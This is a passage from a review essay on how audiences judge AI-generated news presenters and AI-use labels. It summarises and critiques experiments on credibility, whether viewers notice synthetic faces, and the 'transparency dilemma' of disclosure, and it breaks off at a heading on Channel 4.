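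Whether a gap of 0.4 points is large depends on how much people's ratings vary. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically fall from the average, was about 1.03 points, so the gap is 0.39 standard deviations. If one listener were picked at random from each group, the one who heard the human would give the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the voices were equally credible. Because the groups were small, this estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 standard deviations.

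The researchers also asked about intentions. Listeners who heard Samantha were, if anything, slightly keener to learn more about the topic (4.79 against 4.61) and to do something about it, such as downloading a tornado warning app (3.38 against 3.25). Both differences could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that people "respond to the message in the same manner" whoever delivers it, but that is a stronger claim than their data support. With two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations. For groups of 74 and 72, that is 0.46 standard deviations. They could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect on intentions, and were a little lucky to find the one on credibility.

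Still, the purpose of a weather warning is to get people to act, and nothing here suggests that the synthetic voice put them off.

Among the people who heard Samantha, those who scored one standard deviation higher on social presence, the feeling that the newscaster was there with them, scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on credibility. The links between social presence and both kinds of intention were somewhat stronger. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to build presenters with more social presence. But they only measured social presence and did not vary it, and a listener who liked the voice would probably have rated it highly on everything.

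The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it compared a trained professional with a voice that many listeners would have recognised from their own computers, and current neural voices are far better. It may still indicate what a station risks by using the cheapest voice available.

### Similar trust, with a complication

In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro (2025) describe an online experiment in which 152 people watched an AI-generated anchor and 154 watched a human present the same video. Both groups reported similar levels of trust.

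By the formula above, researchers can reliably detect gaps of about 0.32 standard deviations or more with groups of this size. This figure is rough because Breviglieri and colleagues used a more complex statistical model than a simple comparison. If viewers had penalised the AI anchor as heavily as Kim's listeners penalised Samantha, the researchers would have had about a 93 per cent chance of detecting it. They would probably have missed a penalty half that size. The result is therefore good evidence against a large penalty but weak evidence against a small one.

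A bigger problem is that only the people who saw the AI anchor received a description of personalised news technology. If they liked the idea of tailored news, their enthusiasm may have raised the anchor's ratings and hidden a credibility penalty. If the idea made them uneasy, it may have lowered the ratings of an anchor they would otherwise have found more credible than the human. Nobody can tell which from this design.

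### Faces as well as voices

The best evidence on video comes from *Is Seeing Believing?*, in which Danish researchers tested the face and the voice separately. In the last of their three experiments, 365 American adults watched a seven-minute educational video about viruses. One group saw the original recording of an actor, and the others saw a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. Viewers rated the original's message credibility at 6.18 out of 7 and the fully synthetic version's at 5.64, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Changing only the face or only the voice had no statistically significant effect. Tests before and after the video showed that viewers learned about as much from every version.

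To make the fakes, the researchers used software that transferred the actor's movements and speech to a new face and voice, so the synthetic presenter kept the actor's emphasis. A news avatar that reads from a text might do worse because it has to generate its own emphasis, which drew the most complaints about Mirage's anchors. On the other hand, the researchers collected their data in 2023 with a tool that produced a face only 256 pixels square, and a current avatar would look much better.

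In *De lo real a lo ficticio*, Osorio-Andrade, Arango-Espinal and Arango-Pastrana (2024) showed 150 Colombian business students a one-minute, news-style report about SkinSpect, a portable scanner that detects skin disease. Fifty students saw it presented by a real person, 50 by a realistic avatar and 50 by an obviously fictional avatar. On a 5-point scale, they rated the credibility of the information at 3.30 with the human, 2.85 with the realistic avatar and 2.93 with the fictional one.

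In a direct comparison, the two avatars differed by only 0.08 of a point (p = 0.874). The difference between the human and the realistic avatar was statistically significant (p = 0.017), while the difference between the human and the fictional avatar narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0585). Osorio-Andrade and colleagues suggest that a figure that doesn't try to pass for human may avoid the uncanny valley. Treating that gap in significance as evidence that the avatars differ is a common statistical mistake, because two results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and still be practically the same. The realistic avatar was also a poor test of the theory, because students rated its realism at only 2.3 out of 5, and they rated the real person at only 3.44.

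The researchers invented SkinSpect, so the students who doubted the avatar were right, and the human presenter's extra credibility made people more willing to believe something false. Higher credibility is good for an audience only when the report is true, so a lower score is not always a defect for researchers to fix.

Chen, Zeng and Qiu (2025) measured persuasion in *Digital anchors vs. human anchors*. In the first of three Chinese experiments, 128 people watched a human or a digital anchor present a policy on plastic pollution, then rated their willingness to adopt it on a 7-point scale. The average was 5.89 for the human anchor and 4.21 for the digital one. The standard deviation was about 0.56, so the gap is about three standard deviations. Taken at face value, almost everybody who saw the human anchor was more willing to adopt the policy than almost anybody who saw the digital one.

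The change of presenter alone is very unlikely to have caused the original gap. In the second experiment, with 241 people, the human scored 6.09, a realistic 3D anchor 5.32 and a flat 2D anchor 3.92, so much of that gap probably came from using a crude figure. Chen and colleagues checked whether viewers saw the 3D anchor as more human-like by asking how professional it seemed and how well it suited the policy content, so the 2D anchor may have done badly because it was a poor presenter, not because it was obviously artificial.

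The table puts the main comparisons on a common scale. The last column gives the percent chance that a random viewer of the human presenter would give a higher score than a random viewer of the synthetic one. A value of 50 means no difference.

| Study | Participants | What they rated | Gap in standard deviations | Human scores higher, times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, voice only | 146 US students | Credibility of the newscaster | 0.39 | 61 |
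| Breviglieri and colleagues | 306 people online | Trust | No clear difference | About 50 |
| *Is Seeing Believing?*, face and voice | 365 US adults in four groups | Credibility of the message | 0.50 | 64 |
| Osorio-Andrade and colleagues, realistic avatar | 150 Colombian students in three groups | Credibility of the information | 0.55 | 65 |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 128 people in China | Willingness to adopt a policy | 3.0 | 98 |

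Apart from Chen's result, the credibility gaps range from zero to a little over half a standard deviation. This is broadly in line with research on written news. Wang and Huang combined 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* and found that machine authorship slightly lowers credibility.

### Whether viewers notice

Viewers can hold a presenter's artificiality against it only if they notice it or somebody tells them. General tests of AI video suggest that people do not notice very reliably, and viewers of the virus video did not either. After watching the fully synthetic version, 54 per cent said the video had been digitally altered, 28 per cent did not know and 18 per cent said it had not. Of those who watched the genuine recording, 14 per cent thought it was altered and 39 per cent did not know.

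Viewers therefore did better than guessing, but nearly half of those who saw a visibly dated fake did not identify it as fake. They were also asked directly about alteration, while people casually watching the news are not. Because synthetic faces are better in 2026, a broadcaster that does not disclose their use can probably expect much of its audience not to notice.

Some viewers also doubt real people. One in seven viewers of the genuine recording believed it was altered, and the Colombian students were far from sure that a real person was real. In all three experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?*, viewers who suspected alteration found the message less credible, whether or not anyone had altered it. If the suspicion causes the lower rating, the spread of synthetic presenters could make human newsreaders somewhat less credible too.

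### Looks, knowledge and reputation

Viewers may rate a synthetic presenter poorly because it looks or sounds wrong, because they know it is AI, or because they think less of an outlet that would use one. Most experiments don't separate these causes. Kim's listeners could hear that Samantha was a machine, so the results don't show whether they disliked the sound or the idea of a synthetic presenter.

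The Danish researchers tested the effect of looks alone. In their first experiment, with 333 people, they laid a semi-transparent copy of a genuine recording over the original, which produced a double image. The presenter was human and his words were the same in both versions, but message credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8, or about 0.37 standard deviations, nearly as large a drop as Samantha's. When the researchers repeated the test with a fainter double image, credibility was not reliably lower than for the untouched video. Part of the penalty for synthetic presenters is therefore probably due to bad video, which a better model would fix.

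It is less clear how human a presenter should look. Niu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xue and colleagues as evidence that human-like intonation, gestures and emotional expression can strengthen trust, but warn that the effect varies with context. Chen's viewers responded much better to a realistic anchor than to a flat one. But in an experiment in China in April 2021, 200 people found Japanese-style cartoon anchors more attractive than Xinhua's replicas of its own journalists, and in a follow-up people were more willing to watch the anchors they found attractive. The experiment included no human presenter and measured attractiveness, not credibility. Its participants also preferred a "human-like" voice to a cartoonish one, but the human-like voice was a recording of Shanghai television newsreaders, so this shows only that they preferred real newsreaders' voices to an anime voice filter.

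For a broadcaster like DW, which chose a robot, the most relevant finding is probably the tiny difference in credibility between the Colombian avatars. It suggests that a presenter loses little credibility by not looking realistic, at least compared with one that tries to look realistic but is unconvincing.

In *New research reveals who young adults choose to deliver news*, Powers (2026) describes how 46 undergraduates at his American university each designed a presenter while explaining their choices aloud. Some recreated the relatives they had got their news from as children. Others copied Bruce Lee, a YouTuber, or the television anchors Lester Holt and Walter Cronkite. Many aimed for a standard newsreader, typically a middle-aged white man in a suit, and one woman typed "tall white male" because "that's who I've seen on the news". But many also wanted a presenter who looked like them,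 and several Black women chose Black presenters with natural hair.

These findings support the familiarity theory, although "familiar" means different things to different people. They also give some support to tvOne's decision to create presenters who look like different parts of Indonesia's population. Powers's students wanted presenters to look and sound as human as possible, and one was put off because only the presenter's mouth moved. Powers notes that the technology has improved markedly since he collected the data.

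The students chose faces and voices without hearing competing bulletins from them, so their choices show which presenters they find appealing, not which they would believe. The result is also uncomfortable, because a viewer may trust the news more when a copy of her mother presents it, even though the resemblance doesn't make the stories any more likely to be true.

*Voices of Authority?!* (2026) isolated the effect of knowing that a presenter is AI. All 60 participants listened to the same AI-generated educational podcast, but the researchers told one group that AI had made it and gave the other a different account of its origin. Those who knew it was AI felt significantly less need to check its facts and tended to rate the hosts as more trustworthy.

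The machine heuristic predicts this result, though most people would probably guess the opposite. But with about 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. It also tested an educational podcast, where listeners have little reason to suspect an agenda. If the finding holds for news, it would be bad for accuracy, since AI-written scripts need more checking than most.

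The Danish experiments seem to point the other way. In the test with synthetic faces and voices, viewers who were more suspicious that the material had been altered tended to find the message less credible (the correlation was −0.40, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). However, those viewers formed the suspicion themselves, often after noticing something odd, while the podcast listeners were told a fact. People who doubted the message may also have gone looking for a reason.

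Almost nobody has measured the effect of an outlet's reputation. The Danish researchers left out studio branding to isolate the presenter. The closest evidence is Chen's third experiment, with 470 people. The researchers varied the strength of the video's endorsement, meaning signs that an authority or the wider public stands behind the message. They measured how close viewers felt to the presenter and the message, with higher scores meaning closer. With a weak endorsement, the human scored 5.72 and the realistic digital anchor 4.45. With a strong one, they scored 6.00 and 5.86, which is practically equal. The flat anchor rose only from 2.10 to 2.74.

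A well-regarded broadcaster may therefore lend its credibility to a decent avatar. This would give the BBC a large advantage over a start-up, and would benefit anyone who can fake the BBC's logo even more. The evidence is indirect, though. In Chen's second experiment, the realistic anchor scored about the same as the human on closeness (5.59 against 5.75) but persuaded fewer people to adopt the policy, so an endorsement that makes an avatar feel as close as a human may not make it as persuasive.

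Surveys suggest that a news provider's reputation matters a good deal. The University of Oxford (2026) quotes the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026's lead author as saying that people largely continue to trust the news providers they know best.

### What people say they are comfortable with

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* is the most recent large survey to ask about artificial presenters. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in June and July 2025. Of these, 19 per cent were comfortable with journalists using generative AI to create an artificial presenter or author, compared with 55 per cent for correcting spelling and grammar, 53 per cent for translation, 30 per cent for rewriting an article for different readers and 26 per cent for creating a realistic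 image when no photograph exists.

People's comfort with AI news depends heavily on how much of the work humans do. Twelve per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21 per cent if a human had some oversight, 43 per cent if a human did most of the work, and 62 per cent if AI played no part. This should worry an outlet that uses a synthetic presenter for human reporting, as CITE does with Alice, because viewers see the presenter and may well assume that AI wrote the story too.

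The 2025 figures for individual tasks are very similar to those of 2024, even though the share of people who use generative AI every week nearly doubled in that year, from 18 to 34 per cent. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust AI more as they become familiar with it, but it is weak, because using a chatbot at work doesn't get people used to synthetic newsreaders. Only 11 per cent said they regularly see news outlets' AI features that turn articles into video.

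The survey is a limited guide to how viewers judge presenters. Its question combined an artificial presenter with an artificial author, two different things, and it was conducted a year before Mirage's broadcast and KSAT's half-hour. It also measured comfort, which is different from belief. The American students rated even Samantha well above the middle of the credibility scale, yet some of them might still tell a pollster that they dislike the idea of computerised newsreaders. So the survey probably overstates how much an individual bulletin would suffer. It may be a better guide to how an audience reacts when a station announces that it is replacing its anchor.

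Across the six countries, 43 per cent of respondents expected large differences in how responsibly news organisations would use AI, and 28 per cent expected small ones.

### What nobody has tested properly

Each of these experiments lasted only minutes. Regular viewers often develop a parasocial relationship with a newsreader, a one-sided sense of knowing the person, and Kim and colleagues wonder whether people could develop one with a synthetic presenter. Researchers cannot test this with a single clip, and they cannot use one to find out whether viewers would get used to an avatar's blinking or find it unbearable after several weeks.

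Alice is the best-studied presenter with a regular audience. Ndlovu (2024), in *Audience perceptions of AI-driven news presenters*, drew on interviews, focus groups and social media comments. His 50 participants included journalists, journalism students and journalism educators, according to International Media Support's *Holding power to account through generative AI*. Talk Africa reports that reactions were mostly positive, although Ndlovu also warned of challenges from such characters, including disinformation. The study is useful for learning what people notice and worry about, but it had no human newsreader for comparison. People who work in journalism, or hope to, are also an unusual audience because they understand the technology better than most viewers and some may fear for their jobs.

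Averages can also hide differences between viewers. In *AI News and Cultural Storytelling*, Zhang and Hu asked 20 international viewers about the AI anchors that present Chinese culture in English and found three groups, one of them sceptical. When a broadcaster's avatar gets a middling average score, most viewers may not mind it while a minority will switch off.

*The Impact of AI Anchor News* (Chae and Kim, 2024) uses viewing figures to compare programmes with AI and human anchors. Such figures can help because they record what people do instead of what they say, but they measure attention rather than credibility. People may keep watching a presenter they do not believe, or stop watching one they trust because the story is dull.

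The studies' topics are a more serious weakness. The researchers used tornado advice, viruses, a skin scanner and plastic waste, and several deliberately chose neutral subjects to keep politics out. This makes sense in an experiment, but a newsreader's credibility matters most when the story is contested and some viewers would rather not believe it. Viewers might trust a machine more on such a story because it belongs to no party, or less because they can't tell who decides what it says. CITE has already used an earlier version of Alice to profile candidates in Zimbabwe's 2023 elections. Most people in the Reuters Institute's surveys say they are more comfortable with AI in soft news than in politics.

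Finally, the experiments mostly used presenters their viewers didn't know, such as Kim's newscaster and the Danish actor. A real broadcaster would be replacing or copying someone its viewers know. MBN could test whether that familiarity matters, because it has both Kim Ju-ha and her replica. It could have each of them read the same political bulletins, under the same logo, to different viewers for several months.

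## What labels do to trust in news

A broadcaster that ran such a trial would also have to decide what to tell its viewers. Most people say they want news outlets to disclose their use of AI, yet several experiments have found that readers trust an outlet less once it does. Researchers call this the transparency dilemma. It gives outlets an incentive not to disclose, at least where the law doesn't require a label.

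Nearly all the evidence concerns text and images. The main experiments labelled written articles, summaries and photographs, and none showed people a newsreader. They are a decent guide to how readers react when they learn that AI helped make a story, but it is still partly guesswork how viewers react to finding out that a newsreader isn't a real person.

### The readers of Intelligent Press

Toff and Simon (2023) described the dilemma early, calling it a paradox in their preprint *Or they could just not use it?*. They paid 1,483 Americans to read one of three articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of the president's son Hunter Biden. HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up, had generated all three with AI, and the byline credited an invented organisation, Intelligent Press. Some readers, chosen at random, saw a notice above the article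 disclosing that the organisation had used AI to generate it. Some also saw a list of links at the end to the news reports the article drew on.

Readers rated the organisation's trustworthiness (source credibility) from 0 to 10. The average was 5.9 without the notice and 5.5 with it, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or half the gap in Kim's radio experiment. Ratings of the article itself (message credibility) hardly changed. On a four-point scale, readers rated its accuracy at 2.06 without the notice and 2.03 with it, and they found it about equally fair.

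The label made no difference to people who did not trust the news at all, although Toff and Simon had expected people who distrust journalists to welcome a machine, as the machine heuristic predicts. The drop in trust was largest among people who trusted the news most, and it appeared only among readers who did well on a short quiz about how journalists work.

The notice lowered trust mainly when readers saw no list of links. By themselves, the links did little for trust (5.8 with them and 5.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance), so they seem to work by easing a worry that the label creates. Toff and Simon did not test whether a list of weak or partisan sources would have the same effect.

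The label probably mattered more than it would for a newspaper people know, because the outlet was invented and readers had little else to judge it by. The byline may have made the label matter less. Of the readers who commented without having seen the label, 18.6 per cent mentioned AI, perhaps because the word "Intelligent" suggested it.

In a later experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt with 3,861 people, an "AI-generated" label did lead readers to rate a news article as less accurate, according to Copper Sun's *Does labeling content as AI-made hurt trust?* (2026), a blog post by an AI marketing company. Readers also became less interested in the policy the article discussed, though their support for it and their general worry about misinformation barely changed. The accuracy finding may be compatible with Toff and Simon's. With roughly 740 readers in each group, they could reliably detect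 only a drop in perceived accuracy of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, and an experiment more than twice the size can detect smaller drops.

### What people ask for

Toff and Simon also asked the readers in their study what outlets should do. More than 80 per cent wanted outlets to alert people when they use AI, and between 11 and 15 per cent said they didn't need to know as long as the outlet stood by its reporting. One reader suggested that outlets "could just not do this".

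Trusting News, an American organisation that advises journalists on how to earn trust, got a higher figure, 94 per cent. According to The Journalist's Resource, it came from more than 6,000 responses that ten partner newsrooms collected from their own audiences in July and August 2024, some through pop-ups on their websites. People who answer a pop-up about AI probably care about it more than most, so four in five is the safer estimate. That is still a large majority, although it is easy to tell a pollster that you favour openness.

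Trusting News then worked with Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, which put AI notices on real stories and linked each one to a survey. Trusting News reported in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* that 42 per cent of respondents said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, while 30 per cent said it made them more likely to. WYSO's public radio report *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) presents the two surveys together as a paradox.

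The 42 per cent is weak evidence by itself. The respondents selected themselves, 80 per cent had a university degree, and they were estimating how a notice had changed their own minds, which people are not very good at. More interestingly, nearly half of the same respondents felt positive about the information in the notice, against 32 per cent who felt negative. Some of them must have liked being told but trusted the story less because of what they learned.

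### How much to say

Newsrooms that disclose AI use usually choose between a single line and a detailed note (Prajod, 2026, *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*). The evidence conflicts on which is better.

Trusting News and Toff tested AI notices on 3,995 Americans, using made-up stories from a made-up outlet. Some participants saw only a notice that the newsroom had used AI. Others saw longer versions that added, in turn, how it had used AI, that a human had reviewed the result, and why it had used AI. Readers who saw more detailed notices had more confidence in the organisation and were more comfortable with the notice. But confidence was highest when there was no notice, or when the notice stated that the newsroom had used no AI.

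Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 40 people recruited around a campus. Participants read short articles about politics or lifestyle in three sessions. The first session had no notices. In the other two, half of the participants saw one-line notices and half saw detailed ones, which also promised human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet.

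| Notice | Trust in the article (out of 15) | Tokens spent per article to see the source | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 0.31 | 50% |
| One line | 10.4 | 0.42 | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 0.46 | 28% |

The fall in trust came entirely from the lifestyle articles. Readers checked sources more after either kind of notice, but in interviews they said this was mainly because they were curious about the topic, so more checking doesn't necessarily mean less trust.

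Prajod and colleagues based these numbers on only 34 participants. Judging by the percentages, 16 of them saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones. The subscription rate was lowest when AI had written most of the article and the notice was detailed, with four of 18 people subscribing. All participants also read the unlabelled articles first and were then interviewed about the articles and the outlet, which may have made them warier in the later sessions.

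The detailed notices also disclosed more AI use, so the apparent penalty for detail may partly be a reaction to the AI use itself. For a lightly edited article, the one-line notice mentioned only an "extra layer" of editing, while the detailed notice listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. The Trusting News experiment had over a hundred times as many participants and deserves more weight, though the benefit of detail there was concentrated among people who already trusted the news. Two thirds of Prajod's participants still preferred the detailed notice, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of clicking for more.

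### Whether anyone notices

A label can only affect people who take it in. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article came with either the original news agency photograph or a close copy made with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Some readers saw a line beneath the picture crediting the agency or identifying the image as AI-generated, and others saw none. Readers first decided whether they wanted the site's newsletter, then said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

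| Picture | Readers who thought it was AI | Readers who wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Almost half of the people who saw an image captioned as AI-generated said soon afterwards that it was not. They spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, so they weren't rushing. They had to answer yes or no, and many were presumably guessing. The differences in newsletter demand could all be due to chance, though an effect smaller than about five points would have been hard to detect.

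Readers' beliefs about the picture mattered much more. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and had a lower opinion of the outlet, even when the photograph was real. Viewers of the virus video in *Is Seeing Believing?* behaved similarly.

Adena and colleagues also report that AI images raise demand by about 10 points when readers don't realize they are AI. This figure is misleading because it compares people who took an AI image for a real one with people who took a real one for AI. A further analysis in the same paper shows that, among readers who held the same belief about an image's origin, whether it was actually real or AI made no difference to demand.

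Belief may not be the whole cause either, because readers who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake. To check, Adena and colleagues isolated the part of the belief that came from the randomly assigned labels. That part still lowered readers' opinion of the outlet, but the estimate of its effect on newsletter demand was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Placement makes a large difference to whether people see a notice. In a further experiment by Trusting News and Toff, with 2,008 people, more than 80 per cent saw a notice in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. Only 44 per cent saw one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, and for translated articles only 26 per cent did. Longer notices were easier to spot than short ones. Prajod and colleagues put their notices at the top of the page and told people to read them, but six of the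 40 still missed at least one. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an account of the Reuters Institute's latest survey, reports that 24 per cent of people across nine countries recalled seeing an AI label in everyday use in the past week.

Trusting News suggests that a notice people have to click on may be a good compromise, since anyone who wants the information can find it and the notice attracts little attention. But if the notice protects an outlet's reputation because most people miss it, it hasn't disclosed much to them.

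### The outlet, the task and the topic

The experiment with 2,008 people used real stories from USA Today and the Swiss outlet Swissinfo, with the outlets named. Notices about AI-written summaries lowered trust slightly, but the drop wasn't statistically significant, and notices about AI translation had almost no effect. The effects may have been small because people already had a view of the outlet, as Chen's finding about endorsement would suggest, because the notices linked to the outlet's AI policy, or because summaries and translations seem harmless. Trusting News changed all of these things at once and acknowledges that it can't tell which one mattered.

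With the made-up outlet, readers trusted the organisation slightly less if it had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents, but the drop for using AI to write the first draft was not significant. This is odd, because drafting should have lowered trust the most if readers were reacting to how much of the work AI had done. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) observe in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* that earlier research offers little evidence on how disclosures for different tasks compare.

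Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues found a much harsher reaction. In their experiment, 2,011 Americans evaluated news items that varied at random in several features, including whether a human or AI had produced them and which political side's outlet they came from. People judged AI news as negatively as news from the other side. They were choosing in a crowded media environment, where the word "AI" is a quick reason to skip an item, whereas Toff and Simon's readers had already read the article and could see that it was acceptable.

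Researchers also disagree about whether labels affect trust differently when the news is political. Toff and Simon found little difference between the effect on a story about *Barbie* and the effect on one about Hunter Biden, but they had too few readers to be sure. Prajod and colleagues found that trust dropped only for lifestyle news.

It is also unclear which readers mind the notices most. In the Trusting News survey, readers who distrust the news were more likely to complain about them. In the experiment with the made-up outlet, distrustful readers' confidence was so low that no version of the notice changed it. Confidence again fell most among people who trust the news, so a newsroom that relied on the survey would worry about the wrong readers.

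People have become much more used to AI since Toff and Simon's experiment. Simon reports that 38 per cent of people use it for information every week, up from 11 per cent in 2024, and that three quarters of those who ask it factual questions trust the answers. Yet *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12 per cent are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, no more than in the Reuters Institute's six-country survey of 2025. People seem to accept AI answers when they have asked for them but still expect a news outlet to employ journalists.

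### When losing trust is reasonable

A fall in trust sometimes means that a label has worked, though the phrase "transparency dilemma" makes any fall sound like a problem. The loss is warranted when the label reveals something that makes the report more likely to be wrong or leaves nobody checking it.

According to Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI*, the Los Angeles Times used AI to generate counterpoints to its opinion pieces and disclosed that journalists did not review them before publication. A reader who trusts the counterpoints less because of that disclosure has understood it.

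The drop for Intelligent Press looks fairly reasonable too. HeyWire AI advertises its system as "fully autonomous", and a publisher that relies on such a system probably has fewer people to catch its mistakes. Readers could sensibly think an article was accurate and still trust its publisher less next time. The readers who knew most about journalism reacted most strongly, which fits this explanation, since they know which checks might be missing.

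Readers are mistaken if they trust The Conversation less because of a genuine agency photograph. They are usually also mistaken if they trust a story less because the reporter used software to transcribe an interview and then checked the transcript.

A good label would help people tell sound reports from unsound ones, but existing labels mostly seem to make people more doubtful of both. In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, which Toff and Simon summarise, people were more likely to disbelieve AI headlines than human ones, whether the headlines were true or false. Explaining more may help. Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* reports that even people with low trust in news said they trusted an outlet more after seeing one piece of content that explained AI. However, Trusting News has an interest in this result because it recommends such explanations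 to newsrooms, and greater trust is only desirable if the outlet deserves it.

### From an article to a presenter

People apply a label to more than it covers, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to synthetic presenters. One of Adena's participants wrote of the caption under the AI image, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Altay and Gilardi, whose work Prajod and colleagues discuss, found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones written by humans, because they assume that AI worked without supervision. Viewers of CITE's Alice could easily assume, wrongly, that AI also wrote her scripts, and a label such as "AI presenter, script by our journalists" might prevent this.

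If a journalist wrote and checked the script, an AI label gives viewers no reason to doubt a report that a bridge is closed. Thinking less of the presenter is more defensible, since it can't correct itself on air. If the presenter is an interactive avatar, viewers also have grounds to doubt the content.

The effect of prior trust probably carries over as well, so the viewers who mind a label most may be the loyal ones.

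Other findings don't transfer so easily. A one-minute bulletin has no room for a list of links, and a source named on screen is gone in seconds. Detailed notices are also impractical. The 64-word notice that Prajod and colleagues used for lightly edited articles would take about 25 seconds to read aloud, nearly half the bulletin. The figures for sidebars and icons are of little use for television, where a caption can stay beside the presenter's face throughout, as Mirage's did, but people who are listening without watching will miss it.

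Readers usually can't tell that AI wrote an article, so they learn it from the label. Viewers of a stiff avatar already know it is artificial, so the label only confirms it and perhaps even earns the outlet some credit for honesty. Viewers of a very realistic avatar may feel tricked when they see the label. If that is right, labels will matter more as avatars improve.

The little evidence on synthetic voices is mixed. The podcast result in *Voices of Authority?!* is the opposite of what one would expect from the text studies. WKBW's labelled voice worried viewers in Buffalo, but the station had no unlabelled newscast for comparison, so the viewers may have been reacting to the sound, the label or the idea of a synthetic voice.

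### An experiment that would tell

To separate these causes, researchers need four versions of one bulletin, all with the same script and broadcaster's logo. They should show each version to a different randomly chosen group. The synthetic presenter should be a replica of the human one, so that the face and voice are as similar as possible.

| | No label | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human presenter | A | B |
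| Synthetic presenter | C | D |

Comparing trust in an unlabeled human presenter and an unlabeled synthetic one shows how much trust is lost because of how the synthetic presenter looks and sounds. Comparing the synthetic presenter with and without an AI label shows how much trust the label removes, and the same comparison for the human presenter shows how much it removes when nothing on screen justifies it. If the label reduces trust more for the synthetic presenter than for the human, it is making viewers notice flaws they would otherwise have ignored. A broadcaster thinking of replacing an anchor and disclosing the change would care most about the total loss of trust, from the unlabeled human to the labeled synthetic presenter.

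Version B has a false label, which the researchers would have to explain to participants afterwards. Without B, though, they could not tell whether participants disliked AI or only this particular avatar.

Viewers should rate the presenter, the report and the broadcaster separately before they say whether they noticed a label, whether they thought the presenter was real, and who they think wrote the script. One group could see the longer label that credits the journalists. Another could see the label only at the end, as Channel 4 in Britain did with its own disclosure. Planting an error in one story that attentive viewers could catch would also help show whether the label makes them more careful or just more suspicious.

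If a label on a presenter reduces trust as much as the one on Intelligent Press did, by about 0.19 standard deviations, the experiment would need around 435 viewers per version, or 1,740 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between C and D. It would need about 3,500 viewers to detect that the label reduces trust by 0.19 standard deviations more for the synthetic presenter than for the human one. That is far more than any of the presenter experiments had, but fewer than Trusting News recruited for its larger test of notices on written stories.

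## How broadcasters tell viewers, and when they have not

Unlike researchers running an experiment, broadcasters can't make sure that everyone sees the label. People tune in late, listen from another room or come across a clip later on someone else's account. Whether they find out that a presenter is synthetic depends on what the broadcaster discloses, in what form and when in the programme.

### What to disclose

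A viewer of the bulletin about the bridge might want to know whether the face is synthetic, whether the voice is, who wrote the script, and whether a person checked the result. Most labels cover only one of these, as WKBW's "AI-generated voice" label did, so viewers have to guess the rest.

A fuller notice, such as "This presenter is computer-generated. Our journalists wrote and checked this bulletin", takes only four to five seconds to read aloud. The BBC's guidance, quoted by the trade outlet IBC, similarly says it may help to explain how and why the BBC used AI as well as the fact that it did. But a newsroom that says its journalists checked a bulletin when nobody did misleads its viewers more than if it had disclosed nothing.

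### Where notices fail

Captions are the usual choice on television. A caption that stays on screen throughout, like Mirage's, reaches latecomers but not people who are only listening, and it may be too small to read on a phone. Cropping a widescreen clip to fit a phone can also cut off a notice in the corner.

A spoken disclosure reaches only the people listening when it airs. If a radio station announces once an hour that its host is synthetic, someone who listens for 20 minutes in the car has about a one-in-three chance of hearing it. To reach every such listener, the station would have to repeat the announcement every 20 minutes, which would be a small burden because stations already repeat their own names all day.

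Some outlets disclose the use of AI in the name of the presenter or account. LIA's full name mentions AI, but a viewer who hears only the short form has no reason to know that. tvOne added ".ai" to the name of its Instagram account, but a clip loses that label when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

A visibly artificial presenter avoids most of these problems. Cropping the robot out of DW's videos would remove the presenter, and people who join halfway through see at once that it isn't a person. But viewers can't tell from the robot's appearance who wrote its script, and the only equivalent on radio is a voice that sounds like a machine, which stations pay to avoid.

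A notice on the programme's web page is the weakest form, because few people look up a presenter they have no reason to doubt.

On television, a notice that stays on screen throughout works best, because viewers who tune in late or leave early can miss one shown only at the start or end. It takes up a strip of the screen, and the label itself may reduce viewers' trust.

### Channel 4's "Will AI Take My Job?"

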